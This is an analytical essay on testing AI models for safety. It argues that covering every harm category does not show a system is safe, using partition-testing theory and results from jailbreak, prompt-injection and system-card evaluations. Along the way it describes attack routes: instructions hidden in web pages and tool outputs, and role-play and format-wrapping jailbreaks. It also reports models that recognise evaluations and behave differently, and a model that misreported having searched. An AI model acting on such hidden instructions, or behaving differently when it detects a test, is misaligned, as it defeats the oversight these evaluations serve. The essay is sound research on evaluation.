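When an instruction is hidden in a page, the user may be innocent and only want a summary. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, found that different benchmarks cover hidden instructions and direct requests. They sorted 507 types of attack into a grid by what the attacker wants and which layer of defence the attack gets past. HarmBench's attacks all aim to get past a model's safety training. Two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test instructions hidden in outside data, including ones meant to extract information. HarmBench shares no cell of the grid with either of them.

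Memorised text is a dormant fault in Avižienis and colleagues' sense. It enters the model during training, and the prompt that activates it need not mention the person whose details the model outputs.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to Anna in accounts, and it sends the contract to a different Anna at another company. There is no attacker and no harmful request to refuse, so a test of refusals cannot detect the problem. One failure category in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, is using a tool with incorrect parameters, which fits this case. Harms of the same type can also differ in seriousness. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* notes that a privacy harm may be a draft that the user can still delete or a disclosure that nobody can take back.

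A tester can mark "privacy" as covered after trying only direct requests. AILuminate sends each of its privacy prompts separately as text. Maple and colleagues' jailbreak benchmark sends its privacy prompts first as they are and then in disguised forms, and it explicitly excludes agents, tools and multi-turn conversations. Neither test gives the system a web page to read or a file to send. Some prompts might bring out memorised text, but a judge that sees only the exchange may be unable to tell a real phone number from an invented one. Privacy still counts as fully covered in both tests, even though the prompts mostly explore one of at least four parts of F for privacy.

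### Who draws the distinction for AI

In their work for MLCommons, Maple and colleagues use hazard categories for harmful outcomes and attack categories for the ways an attacker tries to cause them. They call the two "complementary and orthogonal", meaning that a tester can combine any attack with any harm. But they also say that an attack's effectiveness varies by harm, so testing each attack on only one harm would not be enough.

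Their taxonomy of attacks has four families, eight categories and seventeen specific mechanisms, and the benchmark uses at least one attack from each category. All of the attacks change the wording or structure of a single prompt. Using them on the assistant above would test the direct request much more thoroughly, but it would not test the hidden instruction or the misdirected file.

The broadest version of the distinction comes from a database led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected descriptions of AI risks from existing frameworks, and by March 2026 they had 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They classify these in two ways. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard and harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The Causal Taxonomy asks three questions about origins:

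- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- Intent: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" answer for mixed or unclear cases.

Slattery and colleagues' discussion of privacy shows why both are needed. They note that people use the word to discuss a model leaking its training data and also government surveillance, which are very different risks. One of their subdomains covers all of the following: leaks of memorised data, private facts that a system correctly infers, and unauthorised sharing.

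The causal side matters just as much for testing. Frameworks describe unintentional risks as often as intentional ones, at 35% each, so a test set made only of harmful requests passes over a large share of what people worry about. (These are shares of the risks in the literature, and they don't show how often each kind occurs.)

But three questions are too few for planning tests. A direct request by a snooping user and an instruction planted in a web page would both be classed as human, intentional and after deployment. Memorised text and the misdirected file could both be classed as AI and unintentional. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from humans and AI systems interacting, and that assigning each risk to one or the other is a simplification. An attack through a hidden instruction, for instance, needs both a person to write the instruction and an agent to follow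 it.

*Astra* (2026), another risk framework, uses the same three factors. Its examples include a healthcare chatbot that spreads misinformation because of poor data and a state that spreads disinformation on purpose. A list of outcomes might put both under "false information", but a tester would look for them in different places.

*ATBench* has separate labels for where the risk came from (8 categories), how the agent went wrong (14) and what harm followed (10). This makes 1,120 combinations, although some may never occur. *ATBench* uses the labels both to control coverage when building test cases and to diagnose failures.

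### Harm lists that already include causes

Someone could object that real harm lists are rarely pure lists of outcomes. Slattery and colleagues' Domain Taxonomy is meant to sort risks by their effects, yet some of its entries are causes, including security vulnerabilities and attacks, malicious actors, and lack of robustness. If a list has a row for attacks, a tester who covers every row has to try some attacks.

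Putting causes on the list can help testers choose which part of X to explore. *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, divides three of its five main categories into subcategories because the failures need different testing strategies. One subcategory covers a drop in response quality when the user discloses a disability. To test for this, testers have to write prompts that disclose one, which a category called "discrimination" would not have required.

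The benefit is smaller when causes and outcomes are separate rows of a single list. Suppose a list had nineteen rows, one for each of Maple and colleagues' eleven harm categories and eight attack categories. Eleven tests, each pairing one harm with one attack, could tick every row but would cover only 11 of the 88 possible pairs. "Privacy" and "attacks" could both be ticked without anyone having tried an attack that extracts private data. Like the bank program's comma fault, such a failure comes from a combination, so testers need a grid with harms along one side and causes along the other.

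Some causes are also too vague to guide a test. "Lack of robustness" could include the misdirected file and nearly every other mistake an assistant might make, but it doesn't specify any conditions to test. Even a specific cell such as "privacy leak through a hidden instruction" covers every web page, wording, language and combination of tools. A tester can try only a few of these and needs a reason to believe that the rest would give the same result.

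## The assumptions under which testing every category would be enough

A category sweep needs that kind of reason too, along with several others. Written out in full, the step from "every category was tested" to "the ways the system can fail were tested" has five premises:

1. The list contains every harm that matters.
2. Inputs within a category behave alike, so a few can stand for all of them.
3. The testers drew their prompts from the situations that the claim is about.
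4. The judge is right about each response.
5. The system behaves in use as it did in the test.

Premises 2 and 3 can partly substitute for each other, but nothing can substitute for the other three. If every privacy prompt gave the same result, it wouldn't matter which ones the testers picked. If testers pick at random from the right situations, the prompts needn't behave alike, because testers can estimate from a large enough sample how often the system fails.

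### Whether the list is complete

Premise 1 can be true of a narrow product. A program that sorts email into two folders can do little except misfile a message, so its designers could probably list every harm. The premise is also true by definition if "every harm that matters" means every harm in a written standard, but then the conclusion applies only to the harms in that standard.

A new model of a general chatbot can misbehave in new ways. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a behaviour that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 and named calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour has no obvious place in AILuminate's twelve categories. Developers sometimes add categories after a launch.

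The best defence is to look for harms that are not on the list. Before releasing a model, Williams and colleagues have it answer real conversations from an earlier model's users. An automated audit then searches the answers for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and anything important is added to the list. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new misaligned behaviour would reach about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and a later audit of real traffic found none. They say the evidence for the audit's sensitivity is limited because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

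Black and colleagues are also reluctant to rely on a list of requirements when testing ordinary software. One of their eleven recommended techniques includes tests written from the specification. Others include modelling likely threats, rerunning tests that caught earlier bugs, and fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs.

### When one test can stand for a whole class

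In software testing, premise 2 has a precise form called a revealing subdomain. *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) introduced the idea while refining Goodenough and Gerhart's theory. A subdomain is a class of inputs, and it is revealing for an error if either every input in it triggers the error or none does. One test per subdomain is then enough.

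A lecture from the University of Washington shows how easily a sensible class can fall short. This program should remove the minus sign from negative whole numbers:

```
if x < -2: return -x
else:      return x
```

The obvious classes are the negative numbers and all the others. The tests −3 and 3 cover both classes and pass. But the program returns −1 for −1 and −2 for −2, so the negative class contains both successes and failures. The revealing classes are the numbers below −2, the pair −2 and −1, and the numbers from 0 up. A tester would already have to know about the mistake to draw the boundaries there.

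Hamlet and Taylor (1990) proved in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that one test per class would establish a program's correctness if each class grouped inputs by both the correct output and the program's actual output. But finding those classes means working out where the two outputs differ, which amounts to proving the program correct without testing it. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) report in *Proportional sampling strategy* Weyuker and Jeng's observation that it is "extremely unusual" for every class to be truly uniform.

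Harm categories are not uniform. If a system gives violating responses to 3% of the prompts in a category, the other 97% don't get them. A score of 0% doesn't prove that a category is uniform, because the testers may have missed the failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on several models. In 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, no run failed. Most of the failures came from a small group of pairs, some of which failed every time.

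Even a single prompt can get both safe and unsafe responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts with different random seeds and different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt for a benchmark and ten or more for a deployment decision.

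A defender of premise 2 could reply that safety training teaches a model to recognise a harm, not just a set of phrases. If so, a model's refusal of one request would be good evidence that it would refuse the same request in different words. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls this structural safety, and calls the refusal of particular wordings behavioural safety. Testers can check for structural safety by rewording requests without changing their meaning and by trying kinds of attack that the developer did not train against. But structural safety would not help with a misdirected file, where the user never makes a harmful request.

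### The chance of finding a failure

Testers who accept that their classes are mixed can try several inputs from each. Let rᵢ be the failure rate of class i, meaning the share of its inputs that lead to failure, and let nᵢ be the number of tests in that class. A random test misses with probability 1 − rᵢ, so nᵢ independent tests all miss with probability (1 − rᵢ)^nᵢ. The sweep finds nothing only if the tests miss in every class. With k classes, that gives

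chance that the sweep finds a failure = 1 − (1 − r₁)^n₁ × (1 − r₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − rₖ)^nₖ

Testers could also ignore the classes and draw all n tests at random from the whole set of inputs. If r is the overall failure rate, then

chance that random testing finds a failure = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose an assistant has twelve harm categories of equal size. It fails only in the privacy category, and only by obeying instructions hidden in web pages. Such instructions appear in 0.1% of the situations in that category, and the assistant obeys them every time. The testers draw 100 situations at random from each category. Tests in the other eleven categories can't reveal the failure, so the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

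The failure rate across all 12 categories is 0.1% ÷ 12, so 1,200 tests chosen at random, without using the categories, also have a 9.5% chance of finding a failure. The two results differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

| What the testers do | Total tests | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 100 situations from each category | 1,200 | 9.5% |
| Draw at random, ignoring categories | 1,200 | 9.5% |
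| Draw 1,000 situations from each category | 12,000 | 63% |
| Draw 2,995 situations from each category | 35,940 | 95% |
| Use only plain typed requests | Any number | 0% |
| Make the hidden instruction its own class | 1 in that class | 100% |

Plain requests contain no web pages, so even a million of them would miss the failure. For this failure, AILuminate's 12,000 typed prompts belong in the fifth row, not the third. A single test is enough in the last row because the new class is revealing, but somebody has to think of hidden instructions first.

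Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, explain the near-tie in the first two rows. When classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, testing by class is never worse than random testing, and it is equally good if failures are spread evenly over the classes. Hamlet and Taylor looked for cases where testing by class is much better and found few. In their simplest model, random testing is at worst about 63% as effective as testing by class. In one of their simulations with 25 classes, testing by class found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. Making the classes more uniform helped only a little. They concluded that testing by class is better only when it puts more tests where failures are likely.

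Real categories differ in size, so giving each one the same number of tests can be less likely to find a failure than testing at random. If privacy made up half of all the situations in the example, about 600 of 1,200 random tests would be about privacy, and they would have a 45% chance of finding the failure, compared with 9.5% for the sweep. If privacy made up only 1%, random testing would have a 1.2% chance, much worse than the sweep.

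Chen, Tse and Yu describe a proof that, if nothing is known about where the failures are, the only way to guarantee that testing by class never does worse than random testing is to give each class tests in proportion to its size. *PSALM* (2025), a paper on software testing, restates this guarantee. The practical benefit of following this rule may be small. In one set of experiments that Chen, Tse and Yu report, dividing the inputs into equal classes with one test each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

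AILuminate lacks this guarantee because it gives every category 1,000 prompts regardless of how often the topic comes up. Equal allocation can still be sensible if some rare categories contain very serious harms. Hamlet and Taylor themselves say that testing by class is the only way to target rare catastrophic failures, and suggest using a fault tree to design the classes. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends testing by class more broadly and says that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are wrong.

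All of this work concerns conventional programs. According to *TopoMap* (2025), nobody had directly applied the existing techniques for testing by class to deep-learning software. The two formulas still hold for such software because they assume only independent random tests and fixed failure rates.

### When finer harm categories help

For the same number of tests, a more detailed list doesn't improve the chance of finding a failure that is equally common in every subcategory. Suppose the testers divide privacy into ten equal subcategories, such as home addresses, medical records and private messages, and draw ten situations from each. If hidden instructions are equally common in all ten, every subcategory has the same 0.1% failure rate as before. The chance of finding the failure is still 9.5%, which is the exact tie in Weyuker and Jeng's result. Drawing 100 situations from each subcategory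 would raise it to 63%, but so would drawing 1,000 from the undivided category.

The subcategories don't help because they sort the situations by what leaks, while the failure depends on how the leak happens, so each new class is as mixed as the old one. Hamlet and Taylor point out more generally that it doesn't matter how finely a division is made as long as a large mixed class remains.

Finer harm categories help when failures depend on the topic. One likely reason for such failures is that some topics get little safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts with more common ones. Without the paper's training method, three models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in the rarer categories and 16.5% in the others. The method lowered the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, but the models still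 failed about 1.7 times as often in the rarer categories.

Suppose requests for malware make up 2% of a broad crime category, and the model fails on 24% of them and on nothing else. A hundred random prompts from the broad category have about a 38% chance of finding a failure. If malware has its own category, ten random prompts from it have about a 94% chance. The separate category helps because it puts more tests on malware, where the model fails.

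How much failure rates vary by harm category can depend on how the request is made. For baseline prompts, Maple and colleagues found violating-response rates from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. When they added attacks, the rates across all categories ranged only from 14.78% to 22.66%. A tester with a limited budget might therefore divide baseline prompts by harm category and attacks by method.

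### Whether the prompts come from the right situations

If a category is mixed, testers have to fall back on premise 3 and treat their prompts as a sample. Suppose n independent tests find no failure. With a true failure rate of r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. A run of 100 prompts with no failures puts the failure rate below about 3%, a clean run of 1,000 below 0.3%, and a clean run of 12,000 below 0.025%.

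Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks often overlook how well these benchmarks rule out common failures. If a system fails on 1% of the prompts in a category, a test of 520 random prompts from that category has only a 0.5% chance of producing no failures. If the failure rate is 0.1%, that chance rises to 59%.

A test that finds no failures also gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a model that typically produces no failures in 2,000 runs, either before or after extra training. The failure rate is probably below 0.15% in both cases, but this doesn't show whether the training made failures rarer. A low rate can still mean many failures in a popular product. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates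 the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, so a rate of 0.025% over ten million queries would mean 2,500 failures.

Above all, the bound holds only for the distribution that the testers sampled. If the assistant in the example passed 12,000 plain requests, its failure rate on plain requests would probably be below 0.025%, but its failure rate on web pages with hidden instructions could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

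Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, so they do not represent ordinary use. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks and so could not determine whether the prompts resemble those.

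The tests may not be independent either. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the rest. If the prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones under Kaur's approximate correction. The bound on the failure rate would then be about 1% rather than 0.3%.

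The strongest defence of premise 3 is to sample from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They used these responses to forecast how common 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be after release. When a rate changed by at least half, they usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. For the categories that allowed a comparison, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts.

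Calculator hacking was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as forecast. Across all 20 categories, the method was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. Williams and colleagues also warn that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance is about 9.5%, as in the sweep of twelve categories, because the expected number of failures in the sample is 0.1 in both cases.

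Past conversations are also a poor guide to new uses. Chen, Tse and Yu note that developers often do not know how people will use a new product, and that usage can change later. Attackers make this worse because they choose inputs deliberately and can repeat any that work, so a failure that almost never occurs in ordinary use can become common.

Hamlet and Taylor distinguish tests meant to find failures, which should use strange inputs, from tests meant to give confidence in everyday use, which should use typical ones. Few tests do both well. AILuminate's mixture of naive and mildly deceptive users was drawn from neither ordinary traffic nor expert attacks, so its percentages are hard to apply to either.

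### Whether the judge is right

Premise 4 is easiest to satisfy when the harm is an event that can be checked directly. If a test measures whether a contract goes to the right Anna, a program can compare the recipient's address with the correct one. Most harm categories require more interpretation, and judges make mistakes.

Suppose a judge recognises a share s of violating responses and misses the rest at random. The tests then detect failures at a rate of s × r instead of r, and the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean results becomes about 3/(s × n). If the judge catches 80% of violations, 1,000 clean results put the failure rate below about 0.375% instead of 0.3%. Testers can estimate s by having people check a sample of the responses, so they can allow for random misses.

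Misses that depend on the route are much more serious. A judge that reads only the chat may see a polite message saying that the contract has gone to Anna, and mark it safe every time. For that failure, s is zero and more tests won't help. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately for each route, or at least leave out results they know it cannot handle. Maple and colleagues left out such results for one of their attack categories.

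People can also disagree about what the judge should count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares a strict definition (harmful responses only) with broader ones that add non-refusals and then gibberish. Including non-refusals adds about 14 percentage points to the failure rate of Google's open model Gemma. Including gibberish adds about 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and almost nothing for Gemma.

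Some misbehaviour is hard to recognise from the answer alone. To detect deception, Williams and colleagues had judges read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They caution that this method may become unreliable if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

### Whether the system behaves the same in use

Premise 5 fails most simply when an operator changes the system after the test, for example by connecting it to email. This is why an MLCommons grade applies to only one configuration. A subtler problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

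Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts came from evaluations. It correctly identified 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations, and wrongly flagged 5.38% of real conversations. The evaluations covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, not harm categories. But the model relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and a harmful request with no context may look just as artificial.

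A model may recognise a test without acting on it, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that making prompts look more like evaluations or more like real use changed the safety behaviour of open models. The effect depended on the kind of clue and on the judge, and the format of a benchmark could dominate the result. The paper recommends testing pairs of prompts, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks like real use, after checking that both mean the same thing. A large difference in behaviour within the pairs would count against premise 5, but similar behaviour would support it only for the clues the testers varied.

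Using real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real transcripts from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The transcripts came from coding work by OpenAI's own staff, so simulations of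 an assistant that handles a stranger's email would need to be checked separately.

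## Results when the categories stay the same and the route to harm changes

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 kept the harm categories much the same but varied something else, and the scores often changed a lot. If a system responded similarly to all inputs within a category, its score for that category would hardly depend on how the testers asked.

A lower score may come from a route that an earlier test missed, from harder examples of the same route, or from a harm that the old list left out. Some of the tests below changed two of these at once.

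### The same requests with and without an attack

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark best isolates the effect of the route because it keeps the underlying request the same. Maple and colleagues sent 24 baseline prompts for each of eleven harm categories to eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download. They then rewrote the same prompts using known attacks and sent each one as a single message. The same judge applied the same written standard to both sets of responses.

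The overall share of violating responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The bracketed counts in the table are out of 192 responses per category (24 prompts to each of eight systems).

| Harm category | Baseline prompts | Under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% (3) | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% (7) | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 8.85% (17) | 20.45% | +11.59 |
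| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% (14) | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% (10) | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% (27) | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Defamation | 11.46% (22) | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Hate | 17.71% (34) | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% (34) | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% (27) | 16.05% | +1.99 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% (39) | 17.67% | −2.64 |

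Violent crimes and weapons had the two largest increases, though a tester who ran only the baseline prompts would have picked them as the two safest categories. Maple and colleagues suggest that systems refuse plain requests in these categories most reliably, so an attack has the most refusals to overcome.

The kind of attack also mattered more than the harm category. Attacks based on role-play and templates drew violating responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8% of the time. Four other attack categories, including encoding tricks, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the baseline.

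The 1.56% rate for violent crimes is uncertain because it comes from only three of 192 responses. Even if the responses were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.5%, so the increase might be fourfold rather than tenfold. The responses aren't independent, because all eight systems got the same 24 prompts.

To select those prompts, Maple and colleagues first ran MLCommons' practice prompts on twelve systems and kept the ones that drew a response judged unsafe from at least two (17%). They ranked these by how many systems had responded safely, and two reviewers chose 24 of the top 75 in each category, preferring short and direct requests. The violent-crime prompts had all met the two-system threshold, yet together they produced only three violating responses in the benchmark itself. The eight systems tested there may be safer than the twelve used for screening. But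 choosing prompts by their unsafe verdicts also tends to pick out cases where the judge wrongly marked a response unsafe, and those mistakes may not recur.

The attacks also benefited from tuning. The benchmark team tried different settings for each attack on three models and kept the settings that worked best. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight systems tested.

### Which systems got worse

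Hardly any of the eight systems had an increase close to the overall average of 7.57 points. The three smaller ones averaged an increase of about 21 points. Since every system counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer violating responses under attack than on the baseline prompts, while GPT-OSS 120B's rate of violating responses rose by 3.3 points.

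MLCommons' earlier jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5 from October 2025, measured an increase of 19.8 points for text systems. The later increase was only 7.57 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop as progress because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The figure for the smaller systems is about the same as before.

A system that does better under attack isn't necessarily robust. It may have recognised the disguise and refused the request regardless of its content, which is the only one of three possible explanations that involves a working safeguard. It may instead have failed to understand the disguised request, in which case a more capable successor could understand it and comply. Or it may have complied in a form that the judge couldn't read. The benchmark results don't show which of these happened.

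### How far the judge can be trusted

The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem. Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 human-labelled responses. The judge passed 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violating.

It would be natural to use these error rates to correct the results. If p is the true share of violating responses, the judge should flag

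share flagged = 0.836 × p + 0.379 × (1 − p) = 0.379 + 0.457 × p

At the error rates measured on the labelled sample, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of responses, even if every response were safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% at baseline, so those error rates can't have held for the whole run. As long as the judge is more likely to flag a violating response than a safe one, its false-alarm rate in each condition can't have been higher than the share it flagged. The labelled responses came from just 15 prompts and may have included a smaller share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the full run did.

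Whether the increase itself is real depends on whether the judge made the same mistakes in both conditions. Let s be the share of violating responses that it catches and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If both stay the same, then

measured increase = (s − f) × true increase

Because s − f is less than 1, the true increase would be larger than 7.57 points. But f may well be higher under attack, since Maple and colleagues find that attacks make responses harder to judge. In the worst case, the judge wrongly flagged 1.56% of the responses about violent crimes at baseline and 16.67% under attack, and the whole increase in that category is false alarms.

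The labelled sample doesn't rule this out. But this seems unlikely to explain everything, because the judge would also have to make most of its extra false alarms on the smaller systems. The benchmark is reasonable evidence that known attacks weaken some systems, but it is a poor measure of how much. MLCommons withholds individual systems' category results for a similar reason, as it can't yet give them proper margins of error.

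### A much larger gap in biology

Results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggest that the gap between plain requests and attacks can be far wider. The card covers two tests of whether models give dangerous help with biology. One uses a standard set of requests, and the other uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Both tests have a "severe" level, but the two levels may not contain the same requests.

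| Model | Standard severe requests handled safely | Severe attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol does well in one column and very badly in the other. Part of the difference comes from how the prompts were selected, because the attackers had targeted earlier models, which OpenAI expected to do badly. The 10.3% therefore reflects both a new route to harm and a choice of prompts that favours the attacker.

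The last two rows are a fairer comparison because the attackers had not targeted either model. Both models handled 99.8% of the standard requests safely, so they would have scored the same on a biology test that used only those requests. Under attack, GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of requests and GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3%, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

A test sorted by harm category can also miss an improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on hard prompts sorted this way, but refused 81.3% of the severe biology attacks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

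Harm category still affected refusal rates under attack, more than MLCommons' pooled results suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks in the "high risk" biology set, 48.3% in the severe violence set and 59.0% in the cybersecurity set. A tester who tried these attacks only on cybersecurity would have badly underestimated the problem in biology.

All of these figures are for the model alone. OpenAI's products have further safeguards, such as classifiers that can block a response, so an attack that succeeds in the test might fail in ChatGPT. But a real attacker can try more than once. In a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model withstands each with probability q, it withstands all of them with probability q^n. For ten attempts, this is 83% when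 q is 98.2% and 13% when q is 81.3%.

Hidden instructions, another route to a privacy leak, can reach a model in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of malicious instructions planted in the output of connectors, which link the model to services such as email, but 69.7% of those that came through search results and function calls. OpenAI describes the second set as having much the same format but stronger attacks, so the drop comes from both the stronger attacks and the different entry point. OpenAI retired both sets by September because newer models were doing so well on them.

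### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

A score can also fall without any attack. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, ran its own prompts on GPT-5.6 Sol before release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. OpenAI's figure for severe biology requests was 94.3%.

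The two testers used different prompts, and SecureBio counted refusals while OpenAI counted safe responses. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to answer some risky questions in safe, general terms instead of refusing. Such an answer could pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's, so harder prompts do not explain the whole 28-point gap, and all of it could arise without a new route to harm.

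OpenAI replaced its standard test of disallowed content with Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that it describes as "highly multiturn" and chose for their difficulty. The multiturn format changes the route to harm. When a model scores lower on the new set, though, the published figures don't show how much of the drop comes from that format and how much from the choice of difficult conversations.

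The effect of choosing difficult prompts is clearest for harassment. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 0.822 on the hard harassment conversations, which means that 17.8% of its responses were unsafe. OpenAI estimates in the same card that about 0.056% of the model's turns in ordinary use would violate the harassment policy. The rate on the hard conversations is more than 300 times the estimated rate in ordinary use.

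Both can be right, because they are averages over different sets of conversations. OpenAI built the hard set around cases that its existing models were handling badly. For the estimate, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5, much as Williams and colleagues did. Suppose one turn in 320 is as difficult as the hard set, GPT-5.5 fails on 17.8% of those, and it never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate would be

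17.8% ÷ 320 ≈ 0.056%

This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real share of difficult turns. Neither figure can replace the other, since the lower one estimates how often ordinary users would see a violating response and the higher one estimates how the model performs when a conversation has already become difficult.

In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the July card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz prefers the figures for ordinary traffic. He argues that for most of these categories, being able to trick a model into a few hateful statements matters little if such statements are rare in practice. That argument is reasonable for hate or gore, where the harm grows with the number of bad responses, but weaker for weapons, where one determined person who gets a useful answer may matter more than a million harmless conversations.

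Estimates from traffic also have problems, because they depend on the method and on which conversations are sampled. OpenAI changed its method so much that its earlier estimate for GPT-5.5 isn't comparable with its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, made three months after the GPT-5.5 card. The earlier estimate works out at 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, and the forecast was 8.6, which is 85% lower. When OpenAI ran both models through the new method, it predicted about the same overall level of violations for each. The sample also excludes conversations with images and users who don't let OpenAI use their data, and people planning something harmful may be more likely to opt out.

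Tests on hard prompts and simulated traffic can even rank models differently. On hard prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were nearly tied, scoring 0.948 and 0.944. In the traffic simulation, OpenAI found that violating sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Small test sets add noise. The extremism scores OpenAI published for its models in July and August 2026 include 0.906, 0.925, 0.943, 0.962 and 0.981. These values fit a set of 53 conversations, where each failure lowers the score by about 0.019. If the set is that size, GPT-5.5's drop to 0.925 from its predecessor's 1.000 was four failures, which is not statistically significant. Even the perfect score would only put the failure rate on such prompts below about 5.5%.

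The judge can be wrong here too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

### Longer conversations and longer tasks

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A model might point a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. Both answers fall in the self-harm category, and only the conversation history differs.

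OpenAI now tests for a related problem, in which no single message shows that the user intends harm but the conversation as a whole does. It also tests models against simulated users, who react to each response and keep pressing the model. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy.

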